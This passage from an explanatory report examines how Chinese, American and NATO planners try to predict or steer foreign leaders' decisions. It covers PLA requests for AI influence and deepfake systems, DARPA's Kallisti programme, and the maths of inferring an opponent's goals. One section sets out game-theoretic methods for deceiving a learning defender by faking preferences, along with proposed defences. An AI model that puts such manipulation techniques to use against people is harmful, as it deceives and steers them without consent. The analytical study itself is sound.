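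The Chinese term in the chapter covers both deterring an opponent and forcing him to act, which Schelling separated as deterrence and compellence. According to the chapter, this requires both sides to reason in a similar way, for example by wanting to avoid war and limit damage. A leader who will fight whatever the consequences is hard to deter. Officers should therefore study the psychology and behaviour of the opponent's decision-makers and fit the pressure to them. In effect, this requires a model of the opponent, though the instruction does not mention AI.

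*Unmasking the Devil in the Details*, from the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute, warns that the series is not "a bible of Chinese strategic thinking" and that its influence on PLA leaders is almost impossible to gauge. The textbook is good evidence that the PLA teaches senior officers to think about an opponent's psychology, but weak evidence of what they would do in a crisis.

### What the PLA is trying to buy

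Probasco and colleagues collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. Many concern tasks such as finding submarines, tracking ships or combining satellite images. In some, the PLA asked for systems that would gather news, social media posts and business data to predict unrest, political tension and natural disasters. One notice was for software to tabulate when, where and how certain kinds of event had occurred and to predict "the future direction of such events".

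Other requests were for cognitive domain operations:

- A system built on a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots, would collect "cognitive domain information" from across the internet and analyse targets in depth.
- A simulator with many software agents would develop social engineering techniques, which use psychological manipulation to get people to reveal secrets or weaken security.
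- A "cognitive operations" platform would map online communities, including their hierarchies and social circles, and show how information and opinion spread through them.
- A deepfake system would build a searchable library from video, audio, images and text in at least ten languages, and put faces from it onto people in other videos.

The LLM system comes closest to an opponent model. It could study what an official has written online and suggest what would influence him, or it could study how a population reacts to events. Probasco and colleagues allow for both readings. The platform for mapping communities would predict how a message spreads, not what a head of government will do after reading it. None of the requests that Probasco and colleagues describe under cognitive operations is for software to forecast a particular foreign leader's choice.

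Most of the budgets were small and the deadlines short, often three to six months, which suggests the projects were experiments and prototypes. The PLA was trying to attract commercial firms that had not worked with it before. The collection contains no classified documents, and Probasco and colleagues did not count the requests by purpose, so nobody can tell from it what share of Chinese effort goes into influencing minds. The notices have also disappeared from the internet, and the study omits references to individual documents because they are sensitive, so readers cannot check the quotations.

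### Is there a Chinese programme to manipulate enemy decisions?

Some analysts think China has already made substantial progress toward using AI to steer an opponent's decisions. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing's War Strategy* describes a systematic use of AI, big data and psychological operations to manipulate enemy perceptions and degrade enemy decisions before and during a war. The institute argues that the PLA, which last fought a major conflict in 1979, is using AI to make up for its lack of combat experience. But it presents its description as the PLA's own definition without quoting a PLA text, so it is hard to tell how much of the strategy's coherence comes from Chinese planners rather than the institute.

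*The Strategic Necessity of NATO's Cognitive Warfare Concept* (Krewson, 2025) gives more specific evidence from documents leaked from the Chinese company GoLaxy and reported by the *New York Times*. GoLaxy, which has ties to Chinese security agencies, says it can track more than 180,000 accounts on the social network X in Hong Kong and has built virtual profiles of more than 2,000 American political figures. Before Taiwan's 2024 elections, its system recommended narratives to weaken the governing Democratic Progressive Party.

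The profiles are the most relevant here because they cover people who make or influence decisions. But the figures are a company's claims about its own product, and a profile may be little more than a file of posts and contacts. In Taiwan, the Democratic Progressive Party kept the presidency but lost its legislative majority. It would be hard to tell from that result whether GoLaxy succeeded or failed.

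Other analysts find that the PLA has more ordinary priorities. *How China Views the Cognitive Element of a War for Taiwan* (Takagi, 2026) examines essays on military theory published in 2023 and 2024 in the *PLA Daily*, the armed forces' newspaper. When writers discussed practical uses of AI, they focused mostly on situational awareness, decision support and unmanned weapons. They discussed cognitive operations mainly as mass persuasion. Takagi concludes that China's most ambitious ideas, the intimidation of elites and the direct manipulation of senior decision-makers, "remain largely theoretical".

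Wang, Lathrop and colleagues at the RAND Corporation reached a compatible result in *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They reviewed more than 100 articles from 16 PLA-related journals and newspapers, along with statements by senior officers. The literature was mostly about improving the "kill chain", the steps from detecting a target to destroying it, by connecting systems and moving data between them. Logistics also came up often. They found that many of the PLA's decision-makers are starting to see that integrating AI will be difficult and could create new vulnerabilities.

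These reviews show that the subject is marginal in open Chinese writing, but they cannot rule out a classified programme, because a secret effort to manipulate foreign leaders would not appear in a newspaper. Analysts who believe a working programme exists still need evidence for it, and so far they have mostly offered ambitions, a supplier's claims and campaigns aimed at the public. The requests for proposals show that the PLA is clearly interested in using AI to find psychological weaknesses and spends money on the problem, but nothing in the open record shows that it can lead a foreign government to a chosen decision.

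### The American decision calculus

U.S. Strategic Command, which is responsible for US nuclear forces, set out a method for analysing an adversary's choices in its *Deterrence Operations Joint Operating Concept* (2006). The document defines the aim of deterrence as "decisive influence" over an adversary's decision-making. It divides the adversary's decision into the benefits and costs he expects from acting and the consequences he expects from holding back. The United States can influence each of these by denying benefits, imposing costs and encouraging restraint.

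A leader may not see restraint as neutral, which is easy to overlook. Suppose the rival leader in the strait is thinking of seizing an islet. He values it at 10, puts his chance of success at 70% and expects to lose 5 in the process, so acting is worth 0.7 × 10 − 5 = 2 to him. He values holding back at −4, because he thinks opponents at home will call him weak and the other state will eventually take the islet.

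The planners could defend the islet, which would cut his chance of success to 30%. They could threaten retaliation, which would raise his expected loss to 8. They could also promise to leave the islet alone if he does.

| What the planners do | Value of acting | Value of holding back | What he does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | −4 | Acts |
| Defend the islet | −2 | −4 | Acts |
| Threaten retaliation | −1 | −4 | Acts |
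| Defend and threaten | −5 | −4 | Holds back |
| Threaten, with a promise he believes | −1 | 0 | Holds back |
| Defend and threaten, but he expects an attack anyway | −5 | −6 | Acts |

These invented numbers illustrate why Strategic Command wanted planners to combine the three methods. The threat fails by itself but succeeds when paired with a believable promise. In the last row, the military preparations have convinced the opponent that an attack is coming, so even the strongest pressure in the table no longer deters him.

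To fill in such a table, planners need to know how a particular leader sees things. Strategic Command therefore told them to tailor deterrence to each adversary, to consider several decision-makers at several levels, and to keep track of their own uncertainty. It warned that adversaries' perceptions would be hard to understand because their values and goals differ from American ones. An adversary with more at stake might also act despite US military superiority.

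### Why a snapshot goes out of date

Strategic Command now has tools for this work. Wright's (2025) report for the Joint Staff, *Who will we—and they—be on Day 30 or Day 1000 in deterrence?*, describes the decision calculus assessment, which covers one action in one context. Most of the AI systems that planners hope to add to this method do not exist yet. Outsiders have no good way to judge how accurate the assessments are.

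Wright, a neuroscientist, calls each assessment a snapshot and argues that people are bad at forecasting how their own or anyone else's preferences will change. They overestimate how strong an event's emotional effect will be and how long it will last. Healthy people predict that kidney dialysis would make them unhappy, for example, yet one study found no difference in mood between dialysis patients and healthy people. In the Second World War, air force leaders on both sides expected bombing to break civilian populations, but civilians mostly adapted.

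Losses change preferences too. Wright argues that by 1916, considering only future gains and losses, no state had an interest in continuing the First World War. Governments fought on partly because of the lives already lost, so an analyst who ignored those losses would have wrongly predicted peace.

Wright also describes a change of mindset that matters in crises. People who are still choosing a goal tend to weigh evidence fairly evenly. Once they have chosen, they concentrate on carrying it out, take in less contrary information and grow more confident. He sees this shift among leaders and publics in the weeks before war broke out in 1914. Believing that war is imminent can cause the shift even if the belief is wrong. Planners who try to frighten a leader by making war look close might therefore make him more confident of winning.

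Much of the supporting evidence comes from students, patients and shoppers, and it is uncertain how strongly the same errors affect a head of government with a large staff. One of Wright's proposed remedies is to apply sentiment analysis, software that estimates emotion from text, to an adversary leadership's public and internal communications to detect rising confidence. Strategic Command would first need research into which signs would give that warning.

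Planning over a whole campaign multiplies the difficulty. With ten options at each turn, six turns produce a million possible sequences, and each would need its own assessment of how the adversary would see his choices after those moves. Analysts can examine a handful of these, and a computer could examine more only if it had a model of the adversary.

### Theory of Mind and Kallisti

DARPA's Kallisti programme is an attempt to build such a model. It began as *Theory of Mind*, the December 2024 notice named after the psychological term for the ability to work out what another person believes and wants. The Sociable's *An algorithmic Apple of Discord* (2025) reported that the new name comes from Greek myth. Kallisti, "to the fairest", was inscribed on the golden apple that three goddesses quarrelled over, which led to the Trojan War.

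The software is meant to model an adversary's beliefs, risks, rewards and strategies. In the strait, it might estimate that the rival leader believes a second submarine is at sea, fears humiliation more than losing a ship, and usually tests a warning once before giving way. The prediction may change if any one of these estimates changes.

DARPA also wanted to track an adversary whose strategy changes. The notice describes splitting a strategy into "basis vectors", a mathematical term for a small set of components that can be combined in different amounts to make up the whole. Suppose 70% of the rival leader's behaviour fits a strategy of avoiding war and 30% fits one of looking strong at home. After a bad election, the mixture might become 40% and 60%. A model that tracked the mixture could detect the change, while one with fixed preferences would keep predicting caution. This would address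 part of Wright's complaint about snapshots, if the leader's actions revealed the change soon enough.

DARPA's solicitation of February 2025 covers compellence as well as deterrence, so the agency wants help getting an adversary to act, not only stopping him from acting. Even an honest offer would be steering if officials used such a model to choose it. The Sociable summarised the aim as predicting and manipulating adversaries' behaviour, but "manipulate" is the publication's word, not DARPA's. In its notice, DARPA promises more options for "incentive frameworks" while "preventing unwanted escalation".

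The programme was to last 30 months, in sprints of 12, 6 and 12 months. DARPA expected to choose several contractors and drop any that missed a sprint's goals. If work began in October 2025, the first sprint would end in October 2026 and the last in April 2028.

GovernmentContracts.us lists the solicitation as inactive from 4 May 2025, a month after proposals were due. DARPA does not appear to have announced any contractors, budget or results since, so the work could be under way, delayed or cancelled. Further details of the programme are in an addendum with restricted circulation.

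Even the scope is a little unclear. DARPA described the aim as a model of "adversarial platform situational awareness" in its invitation to a meeting for bidders. A platform in military usage is normally a ship, aircraft or vehicle, and predicting a destroyer captain's decisions is a narrower task than predicting a president's. The other notices refer to national security decision-makers and scenarios, which suggests the wider task.

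DARPA also funds a separate project, Predictive Psychological Architectures for Decision-Making, to model how decision-makers' personal characteristics affect their choices. The contractor, CoVar (2026), presents it as a way to help people trust AI systems and delegate decisions to them. Similar methods might work on adversaries, but the company does not describe that use.

### Decision-centric warfare

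Other American ideas are meant for the battlefield and need less knowledge of the person on the other side. Bryan Clark, Dan Patt and Harrison Schramm set out decision-centric warfare in *Mosaic Warfare*, a 2020 report for the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a Washington think tank. They argued that US forces rely too much on a few large, expensive units that an enemy can plan against. They proposed many smaller units, often uncrewed, which commanders could combine in different ways at short notice. People would set the tasks, and software would help choose the units.

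The enemy would then face too many dilemmas at once. For example, a commander might detect four groups of drones approaching, any of which could carry missiles, jammers or only cameras. Switching on his radar to find out would reveal its position, but leaving it off would force him to guess. Moving his missiles to meet one group would expose him to another. It matters little to the attacker which option he chooses, as long as all of them are poor and he decides late.

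US commanders already treat attacks on an enemy's sensors and command systems as a priority. As evidence, the Atlantic Council's *Information fires* cites May 2025 testimony to Congress by Admiral Samuel Paparo, the head of US Indo-Pacific Command. But it argues that American doctrine, organisation and purchasing are not yet suited to carrying out such attacks fast enough or on a large enough scale.

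In *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, Annett (2026) argues that a force with AI can gain an advantage through decisions that channel an opponent "toward predictable pathways". Annett is a research fellow at the US National Defense University, writing in a personal capacity. Channelling an opponent is a more precise aim than overwhelming him, and the two aims conflict. A commander with too many dilemmas may freeze, lash out or follow a standing order, and the attacker will find it harder to predict which. An attacker who wants a predictable reaction would do better to leave him a few options and make one of them look attractive.

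### The Director of Cognitive Advantage

The White House has had an official whose work includes this more precise kind of influence. In The Cipher Brief's interview *The Country's First 'Cognitive Advantage' Chief*, Shawn Chenoweth, Director of Cognitive Advantage at the National Security Council, said his task was to give the president an "information" option alongside diplomatic, military and economic ones.

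Chenoweth gave the example of a counter-terrorism suspect who usually goes to a certain café. If US officials could get him to choose a different one on the day of an arrest or strike, the operation might be less risky. They might also prompt him to use his phone, which would make him easier to find. Both would be clear cases of steering. In another example, negotiators seeking land for a base would find out what motivates the other party besides money and what might stop it from agreeing.

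He introduced these as suppositions, not as evidence that anyone has done them. Chenoweth did say that advertising-style data already makes it possible to find a man of military age who likes the colour red and the television series *Magnum, P.I.*, and to write messages for someone like him. Reaching such a person is easier than getting him to act. Chenoweth also stressed that there is "no control" in the information space, where an advantage won in the morning can be gone by noon. He thought the government needed the equivalent of an aircraft carrier group working there around the clock.

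### NATO's cognitive warfare concept

NATO first presented its work on cognitive warfare as defence. *Allied Command Transformation develops the Cognitive Warfare Concept to Combat Disinformation* (July 2024) described a concept to protect the alliance from adversaries who spread lies to undermine public trust. The finished version is dated 2025, and Small Wars Journal calls it recently approved.

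Krewson, the concept's architect, gives a broader account of cognitive warfare in her own name. She defines it as the deliberate targeting of human and machine cognition to influence how people think, feel and act. Its aims include obscuring the truth and causing "decision paralysis". She attributes these methods mainly to adversaries, but wants NATO to be able to contest this space as well as defend itself. The NATO Chief Scientist is more direct in the foreword to a report on the subject, writing that the alliance needs to understand human cognition partly to "better predict, manipulate and make sense of adversary behaviour", and that it should invest in the ability to conduct cognitive warfare as well as defend against it.

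Girodano (2026), who worked on NATO's first studies of cognitive warfare from 2018, insists in *Cognitive Warfare 2026* that it is more than psychological operations "with better tools". Critics doubt that the concept is distinct enough to be useful. According to ComplexDiscovery, the German researchers Christoph Deppe and Gary Schaal argued in 2024 that it suffers from "conceptual stretching" and blurs into neighbouring ideas. A definition that covers any attempt to influence how people think would include most advertising and diplomacy, and would not help a planner much to decide which enemy decision to influence or how.

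Krewson's main example of cognitive warfare paralysing a decision is the response to the chemical attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, in August 2013. Russian media and officials suggested that the attack was staged. President Barack Obama had called the use of chemical weapons a "red line", but the United States did not strike Syria and accepted a settlement that Russia had brokered. A weakness of this example, as with Crimea, is that Russia was encouraging governments to do what many of their own politicians already preferred. The British parliament voted against military action within days of the attack, Congress was reluctant, and the Iraq War had left the public in both countries wary of intelligence about weapons.

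### Confusing, deterring or choosing for the target

Several of these doctrines aim both to confuse an enemy commander and to deter or steer him. These aims conflict because confusing him means spoiling his information, and he can be deterred or steered only if he takes in what he is meant to see.

| Doctrine or project | Main aim towards the target | How far it has got |
|---|---|---|
| PLA attacks on command systems | Confuse or paralyse it | The PLA has cyber and jamming forces; many AI additions are experiments |
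| Cognitive domain operations | Demoralise the public, influence leaders | In use against Taiwan's public; largely theory for leaders |
| *Science of Military Strategy* | Deter or compel it | Taught to senior officers |
| Decision calculus assessment | Deter it | Method in use; accuracy unknown |
| Decision-centric warfare | Confuse it | Think-tank proposal |
| Kallisti | Deter it or choose for it | Research solicitation; no known result |
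| Director of Cognitive Advantage | Choose for it | Post created; examples hypothetical |
| NATO's cognitive warfare concept | Defend against it, and influence it in turn | Approved concept |

Judging by what they publish, American planners come closest to wanting to use AI to determine what a foreign leader decides. They also publish more than Chinese planners do, so the comparison may make China look more restrained than it is. Apart from the chatbots the CIA uses to imitate foreign leaders, the known methods governments use to predict or steer leaders' decisions still depend mainly on human analysts.

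The aims can also conflict within one government. In the strait, the planners send their private letter because the model predicts that the rival leader will recall his ships when he reads it. But an hour earlier, a cyber unit following a different doctrine cut the link between his headquarters and the fleet. The leader reads the letter and decides to withdraw, but he cannot reach his captains. The planners see the ships hold their course and conclude that he has refused.

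## Inferring what an opponent wants from what it does

To fill in a decision calculus like the one for the disputed islet, planners need numbers for what the rival leader values and expects. They can't observe these directly, but they can infer them from what he does. Economists and computer scientists have developed methods for this, mostly to study people such as shoppers, drivers and poachers.

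The US military has been interested in inferring opponents' intentions for about two decades. In autumn 2004 DARPA started RAID (Real-time Adversarial Intelligence and Decision-making), a programme to predict what irregular fighters would do next in a city battle. *Toward a Research Agenda in Adversarial Reasoning* (Kott and Ownby, 2015) places RAID within a wider effort to use computers to infer an enemy's perceptions, intentions and actions. Kallisti appears to pursue the same goal with national leaders.

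### The noisy-choice rule

People don't always do what seems best for them, and a model that assumed they did would fail the first time a leader surprised it. Most methods therefore use a noisy-choice rule, which makes better options more likely but none of them certain. If U(*a*) is the value of action *a* to the leader, the chance that he takes it is

P(*a*) = exp(λU(*a*)) ÷ the sum of exp(λU(*b*)) over every option *b*.

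The rationality parameter, λ, sets how closely the opponent follows its own interests. Suppose escalating is worth 1 more to the opponent than holding back. If λ is 0, the opponent is equally likely to do either. If λ is 1, it escalates 73% of the time, and if λ is 5, more than 99% of the time.

The noise can reflect the observer's ignorance rather than the leader's irrationality. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive the rule for a person who always picks his best option but knows things the observer doesn't, such as what his navy chief told him that morning. If these hidden considerations follow a certain probability distribution, his choices look random to the observer in the way the rule describes. Researchers in machine learning reach the same formula by assuming that people prefer to vary their behaviour, and others use it to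 represent human error. A low λ may therefore mean that a leader is erratic, or only that outsiders know little about his situation.

### Updating a guess about the opponent

The simplest opponent model has only a few types of leader. Suppose the planners in the strait think their rival is either cautious and escalates with probability 0.2 in each confrontation, or resolute and escalates with probability 0.6. With λ at 1, the noisy-choice rule gives these probabilities if a cautious leader values escalating 1.39 less than holding back and a resolute leader values it 0.41 more. The planners have no idea which type he is, so they start with even odds.

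Analysts can use Bayes' rule to update the odds that a leader is resolute rather than cautious. After each move, they multiply the odds by the probability that a resolute leader would make that move, divided by the probability that a cautious leader would. This ratio is 0.6 ÷ 0.2, or 3, for an escalation and 0.4 ÷ 0.8, or one half, for holding back.

Over three confrontations, the leader escalates twice and then holds back. The odds that he is resolute start at 1 to 1, rise to 3 to 1 and then 9 to 1, and fall to 4.5 to 1, which is a probability of about 0.82. To forecast his next move, the planners weight each type's chance of escalating by the probability that he is that type. The chance that he escalates is then 0.82 × 0.6 + 0.18 × 0.2, or about 0.53.

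This assumes that every move reflected his type. Suppose the planners learn that the second escalation was a bluff, a show of force he would have staged whether he was cautious or resolute. It is then no evidence of his type, so they drop it and the odds fall to 1.5 to 1. A bluff might even suggest caution, because a leader who is willing to fight has less need to pretend. If a cautious leader is twice as likely to stage one, the odds fall to 0.75 to 1. If the bluff was instead the third move, and either type would have held back to lull the other side, the odds rise to 9 to 1.

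| How the planners interpret the three moves | Chance he is resolute | Chance he escalates next time |
|---|---|---|
| All sincere | 0.82 | 0.53 |
| One escalation was a bluff that either type would stage | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| One escalation was a bluff, twice as likely from a cautious leader | 0.43 | 0.37 |
| Holding back was a bluff that either type would stage | 0.90 | 0.56 |

If escalating meant attacking, the choice between war and peace could depend on how the planners interpret one past event. The first forecast is above the one-half threshold for striking first in Schelling's table, and the second is below it.

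### From types to goals

Real leaders vary more than a two-type model allows. Inverse reinforcement learning instead describes a leader with a reward function, which scores each situation by features such as territory held, ships lost or humiliation at home. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) introduced the method. In a common version, the computer starts with a guess about how much weight the leader gives each feature. It works out how someone with those weights would behave over a series of moves, compares this with what the leader did, and adjusts the weights to improve the match. If a leader kept giving up good positions to avoid a public retreat, the computer would end up putting a high weight on humiliation.

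Because the method uses whole sequences of decisions, it can account for a move that leaves an opponent worse off now but better off later. It may also be more useful than copying past behaviour when a situation has never occurred, because someone's preferences may carry over to it. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars heavily, so there was little past variation to learn from. Economists estimated what Danish drivers wanted from their cars and used this to forecast the effects of tax rates the country had never tried. Planners considering an unprecedented threat would like to forecast a foreign leader's response in the same way.

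The largest published real-world application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps. Its developers used 110 million trips to estimate how travellers trade off factors such as traffic, distance, hills and scenery, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%.

### Learning how an attacker responds

Unlike drivers using Google, a military opponent is trying to defeat the side that studies its behavior. The research closest to the military problem uses Stackelberg security games, in which a defender commits to a pattern of protection and an attacker studies it before choosing a target. Los Angeles airport, the US Coast Guard and the Federal Air Marshal Service have used scheduling systems based on these games.

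*Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) gives a small example. A defender has one guard for two targets, A and B, and loses 1 if an attack on either succeeds. The attacker gains 3 if an attack on A succeeds and 1 if an attack on B does. The defender does best to guard A three-quarters of the time and B the rest. An attack on A then succeeds one time in four, for an average gain of 0.75, and an attack on B succeeds three times in four, also for 0.75. By convention the attacker breaks the tie in the defender's favour and attacks A, so the defender loses 0.25 on average. A defender who didn't know what the attacker wanted would split the guard's time evenly and lose 0.5 on average.

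Defenders usually have to learn the attacker's values from past attacks. *Machine Learning Techniques for Stackelberg Security Games* (De Nittis and Trovò, 2018) describes one common model, in which the value of a target is a weighted sum of how well guarded it is, what the attacker stands to gain and what he risks. A computer finds the weights that make the recorded attacks most likely under the noisy-choice rule.

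The fitted weights can misrepresent people's motives. When researchers fitted this model to experiments with volunteers, the weights implied that people were attracted to heavily guarded targets, although the volunteers had mostly attacked targets with moderate or low protection. The researchers dealt with this by letting the model distort probabilities, since people seem to treat high chances of being caught as higher than they are and low chances as lower.

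The amount of data a defender needs depends on how much it assumes about its opponent. *Learning Adversary Behavior in Security Games* (Sinha, Kar and Tambe, 2015) showed that for a standard noisy-choice model with T targets, the number of observations needed grows roughly as T log T. Going from 10 targets to 100 therefore multiplies the data required by about 20. A more flexible model needed more data but predicted poaching in Uganda's Queen Elizabeth National Park better.

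A defender who can choose which patrols to test may need less data. *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues, 2022) cuts the number of tests needed against a fully rational attacker from the order of *n*³ to roughly *n*, where *n* is the number of targets. With 100 targets, that is a hundred tests instead of a million, ignoring constants and logarithms.

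But more data of the same kind may not help. Sinha and colleagues investigated why models that predicted attacks accurately had sometimes led to poor patrol plans. They concluded that a large record of attacks against a few patrol patterns is not enough, because the defender also needs to know how attackers would respond to patterns it has not yet used.

Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, proved that in some games a defender who never varies its policy cannot learn enough to choose a good one, however long it watches its opponent. It has to try different policies, choosing those that will reveal most about the opponent. Even then, in the hardest cases, halving the loss from imperfect knowledge takes four times as many observations. In a simulated anti-poaching game, their method of choosing which policies to try roughly matched or beat the alternatives.

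Park rangers can try a different patrol every week, but a nuclear-armed state that varied its threats to see how a rival reacted could start a war. Most of what the state knows about the rival's reactions will therefore come from policies it adopted for other reasons, and it may never have tried anything like the policy it is now considering.

### Many goals fit the same behaviour

Some uncertainty about goals remains even with unlimited data. In the noisy-choice rule, λ and the values appear only as a product, so doubling how much a leader cares about everything and halving how consistently he chooses leaves his behaviour unchanged. Ng and Russell called a related problem degeneracy. If a leader valued every outcome equally, no action would be better than another, so that assumption is consistent with whatever he does. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement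 learning* that even perfect information about someone's optimal behaviour does not determine what he wants.

Several explanations can fit the same past behavior. This matters because, as Rawat and Rust show, they can give different forecasts once the environment changes. Observing the same person in two sufficiently different environments helps, and some forecasts are the same under every explanation that fits. But an analyst has to check which forecasts those are, and cannot tell from a model's fit to the record alone.

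These results assume that people pursue their goals fairly well, apart from some noise. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They treat behaviour as the product of a goal and a planner, which is the process, sound or faulty, that turns the goal into action. For any goal, some planner would produce the observed behaviour. For example, a leader who always keeps the peace may be someone who wants peace and plans well, or someone who wants war and plans badly every time.

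Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the second explanation isn't much more complicated than the first, so complexity is a weak reason to reject it. Someone who has written a program describing the first leader can describe the second by adding a few instructions that reverse both the goal and the planner. More observation won't necessarily show which explanation is right, because both predict the same actions.

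The second leader is implausible, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that ruling him out requires assumptions about how people go wrong, and that these cannot be inferred from behaviour alone. People share many of these assumptions, so they often agree about who is being foolish. The assumptions may be less reliable when applied to a secretive government whose leader gets his information from frightened subordinates.

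More realistic explanations can call for different responses. Suppose the rival leader has sent ships into the strait. He may want the islet and have judged the risks correctly, or he may want to be left alone and wrongly believe that a show of force will make the other side back off. A firm threat might stop him in the first case. In the second, a promise of restraint would work better, because a threat might convince him that an attack is coming.

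Analysts can use other evidence to choose between the two, such as speeches, intercepted messages and defectors' accounts. This reduces the ambiguity but is unlikely to remove it in a domain as broad as crisis decision-making. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that researchers will never realistically eliminate ambiguity and mistaken models of behaviour, except possibly in very narrow domains.

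### Few crises

Google had 110 million trips to learn from, while a head of government may face only a handful of serious crises in a career. De Nittis and Trovò note a similar contrast in security games, where poachers strike often enough to supply useful data but attacks on infrastructure are rare. Even in the experiments with volunteers, researchers had too little data on each person, so they modelled the population as a whole. Modelling one particular leader is harder than modelling a population, and there is less data to do it with.

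If the rival really is resolute, planners who start with even odds between the two types of leader will need about eight confrontations, on average, to become 95% sure of it. The number is that low because the two types differ a great deal. If the cautious type escalated with probability 0.3 and the resolute type with probability 0.4, planners would need about 130 confrontations.

With only three confrontations, the starting guess matters almost as much as the evidence. If planners started with a 20% chance that the leader is resolute, instead of 50%, the same three moves would raise their estimate to 53%, and they would put the chance of another escalation at 0.41. Two teams with different starting guesses could therefore apply Bayes' rule correctly to the same facts and give opposite advice.

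Crises also differ. Disputes over an islet and over a shot-down aircraft involve different stakes, forces and advisers, and the leader may have learned lessons in between. Analysts can add smaller incidents, trade disputes or other leaders' crises to the data, but these help only to the extent that people behave alike in all of them, which the analysts would need to establish.

### Governments are not single minds

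A government may not have consistent preferences to infer. Suppose three equally strong factions are deciding between a blockade, talks and withdrawal.

| Faction | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navy | Blockade | Talks | Withdrawal |
| Foreign ministry | Talks | Withdrawal | Blockade |
| Treasury | Withdrawal | Blockade | Talks |

If a government's factions vote on two options at a time, blockade can beat talks, talks can beat withdrawal, and withdrawal can beat blockade. Each faction is consistent, but no single ranking describes the government's choices. A model fitted with a single ranking would treat some of those choices as noise and make the government look erratic, when its choices depended on which two options were put to a vote.

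Kott and Ownby describe CADET, a US Army planning program that could produce plausible plans without considering how errors, trust and fear spread through the enemy's chain of command. Officers who didn't know which plans came from CADET gave its plans an average grade of 4.2, compared with 4.4 for plans by human staff. A plan can therefore seem to anticipate the enemy while containing very little about how the enemy decides.

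The objection is weaker when a dictator makes the main decisions himself. Planners can also avoid it by learning only how a government responds, without attributing goals to it, as Sinha and colleagues did with poachers. But they then lose the ability to forecast its response to something new, which is the main advantage of knowing an opponent's goals. A change of minister could also make the old pattern of responses useless.

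### Teaching the learner a false model

An opponent who knows that someone is learning from his behaviour can change it. In the two-target game, suppose the attacker responds to every patrol as if A were worth only 1 to him. The defender concludes that he finds the two targets equally attractive and splits the guard's time evenly between them. The attacker then attacks A, which is unguarded half the time. He gains 1.5 on average instead of the 0.75 he would have gained by behaving honestly, and the defender loses 0.5 instead of 0.25. The defender cannot detect the trick because someone who really valued A at 1 could behave in the same way.

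Gan and colleagues proved that this happens throughout this class of games. The attacker can always get its best possible result by leading the defender back to its maximin strategy, which gives the defender the best guaranteed result whatever the attacker wants. The defender can work out that strategy without any data, so it then gains nothing from learning.

Later work extended the result beyond guards and targets. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) showed that in any finite game of this form, the player who moves second can efficiently compute false preferences that are at least close to the best possible lie. In one example, the second player's gain from lying, relative to honesty, has no upper limit. The first player's only protection is that it can always fall back on its maximin result. *Optimal Private Payoff Manipulation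 against Commitment in Extensive-form Games* (Chen, Deng and Li, 2022) also gave efficient ways to compute the best lie in games with several moves.

A player who wants to deceive the other side needs to know what it wants, but he can learn that too. In *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer* (2023), a patient player explores the other side's preferences until he finds the best deception, then uses it.

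The player who moves first can also deceive. *Optimism as a Vulnerability* (2026) describes a leader who rewards an action until a learning opponent comes to favour it, and then changes policy. In some games, but not all, this earns the leader more than the best policy it could have openly committed to. An army that hides an attack behind its usual autumn exercise does much the same thing.

These proofs assume conditions that favor the deceiver. Gan and colleagues ignore what the deceiver loses by pretending while the other side is learning, because they assume the deceiver will benefit for many rounds afterwards. In a crisis that loss can be enormous. A resolute leader who wants to seem cautious has to hold back in confrontations he might win, and a cautious one who wants to seem resolute has to risk war. False lessons are therefore more likely to come from exercises, speeches and planted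 documents, where the deceiver gives up little by pretending. Gan and colleagues also point out that the incentive to mislead disappears when both sides want the same thing.

A perfect deception would also require detailed knowledge of the other side's learning method, which governments would presumably keep secret. A crude deception may not require this knowledge, since a single bluff moved the planners' forecast from 0.53 to 0.44, and the leader could attempt it without knowing Bayes' rule.

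Researchers have proposed two main defences. Gan and colleagues suggest that the defender deliberately depart from the strategy that looks best against the preferences it has learned. In the two-target game, it could announce that it will always guard B slightly less than its calculations recommend, say 49% of the time instead of 50%. An attacker who claims to value the targets equally must then attack B or reveal that he lied. Attacking B gains him about 0.5, less than the 0.75 he would have gained by being honest.

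The general version is a policy that sets a response to every type of attacker the defender might think it faces, chosen to minimize what an attacker gains by lying. Gan and colleagues tested such policies in randomly generated games. The defender usually lost little by ignoring deception, but it lost much more when the attacker could pose as someone whose gains exactly matched the defender's losses, which is a natural pose for an enemy. In those games, the best policy sometimes left the defender nearly as well off as it would have been against an honest attacker.

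Haghtalab and colleagues suggest learning more slowly. If the learner waits before acting on what it observes, an opponent that misleads it today must wait longer to benefit. Suppose payoffs in each round run from 0 to 1, and the opponent values each round at γ times the one before. If the learner waits D rounds, a rational opponent will never sacrifice more than γ^D ÷ (1 − γ) today to mislead it. With γ at 0.9, this limit is about 0.05 for a delay of 50 rounds. For a delay of 20 rounds it is above 1, which gives no protection because an opponent can't sacrifice more than 1 in a single round anyway.

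That could work for park rangers or an online shop, which have thousands of encounters to learn from. But the planners in the strait will see only a few of their rival's moves and want to act on each one immediately, so the rival has a strong reason to make them misleading.

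## How well AI predicts leaders and crises

Intelligence agencies have profiled foreign leaders from a distance since at least the Second World War. In 1943 the psychoanalyst Walter Langer wrote a study of Adolf Hitler for the Office of Strategic Services, the forerunner of the CIA. He had never met Hitler and relied on published material and interviews with people who had. Langer listed several ways Hitler's career might end, including assassination, a military revolt and insanity. He thought the most plausible was suicide, which is how Hitler died in April 1945.

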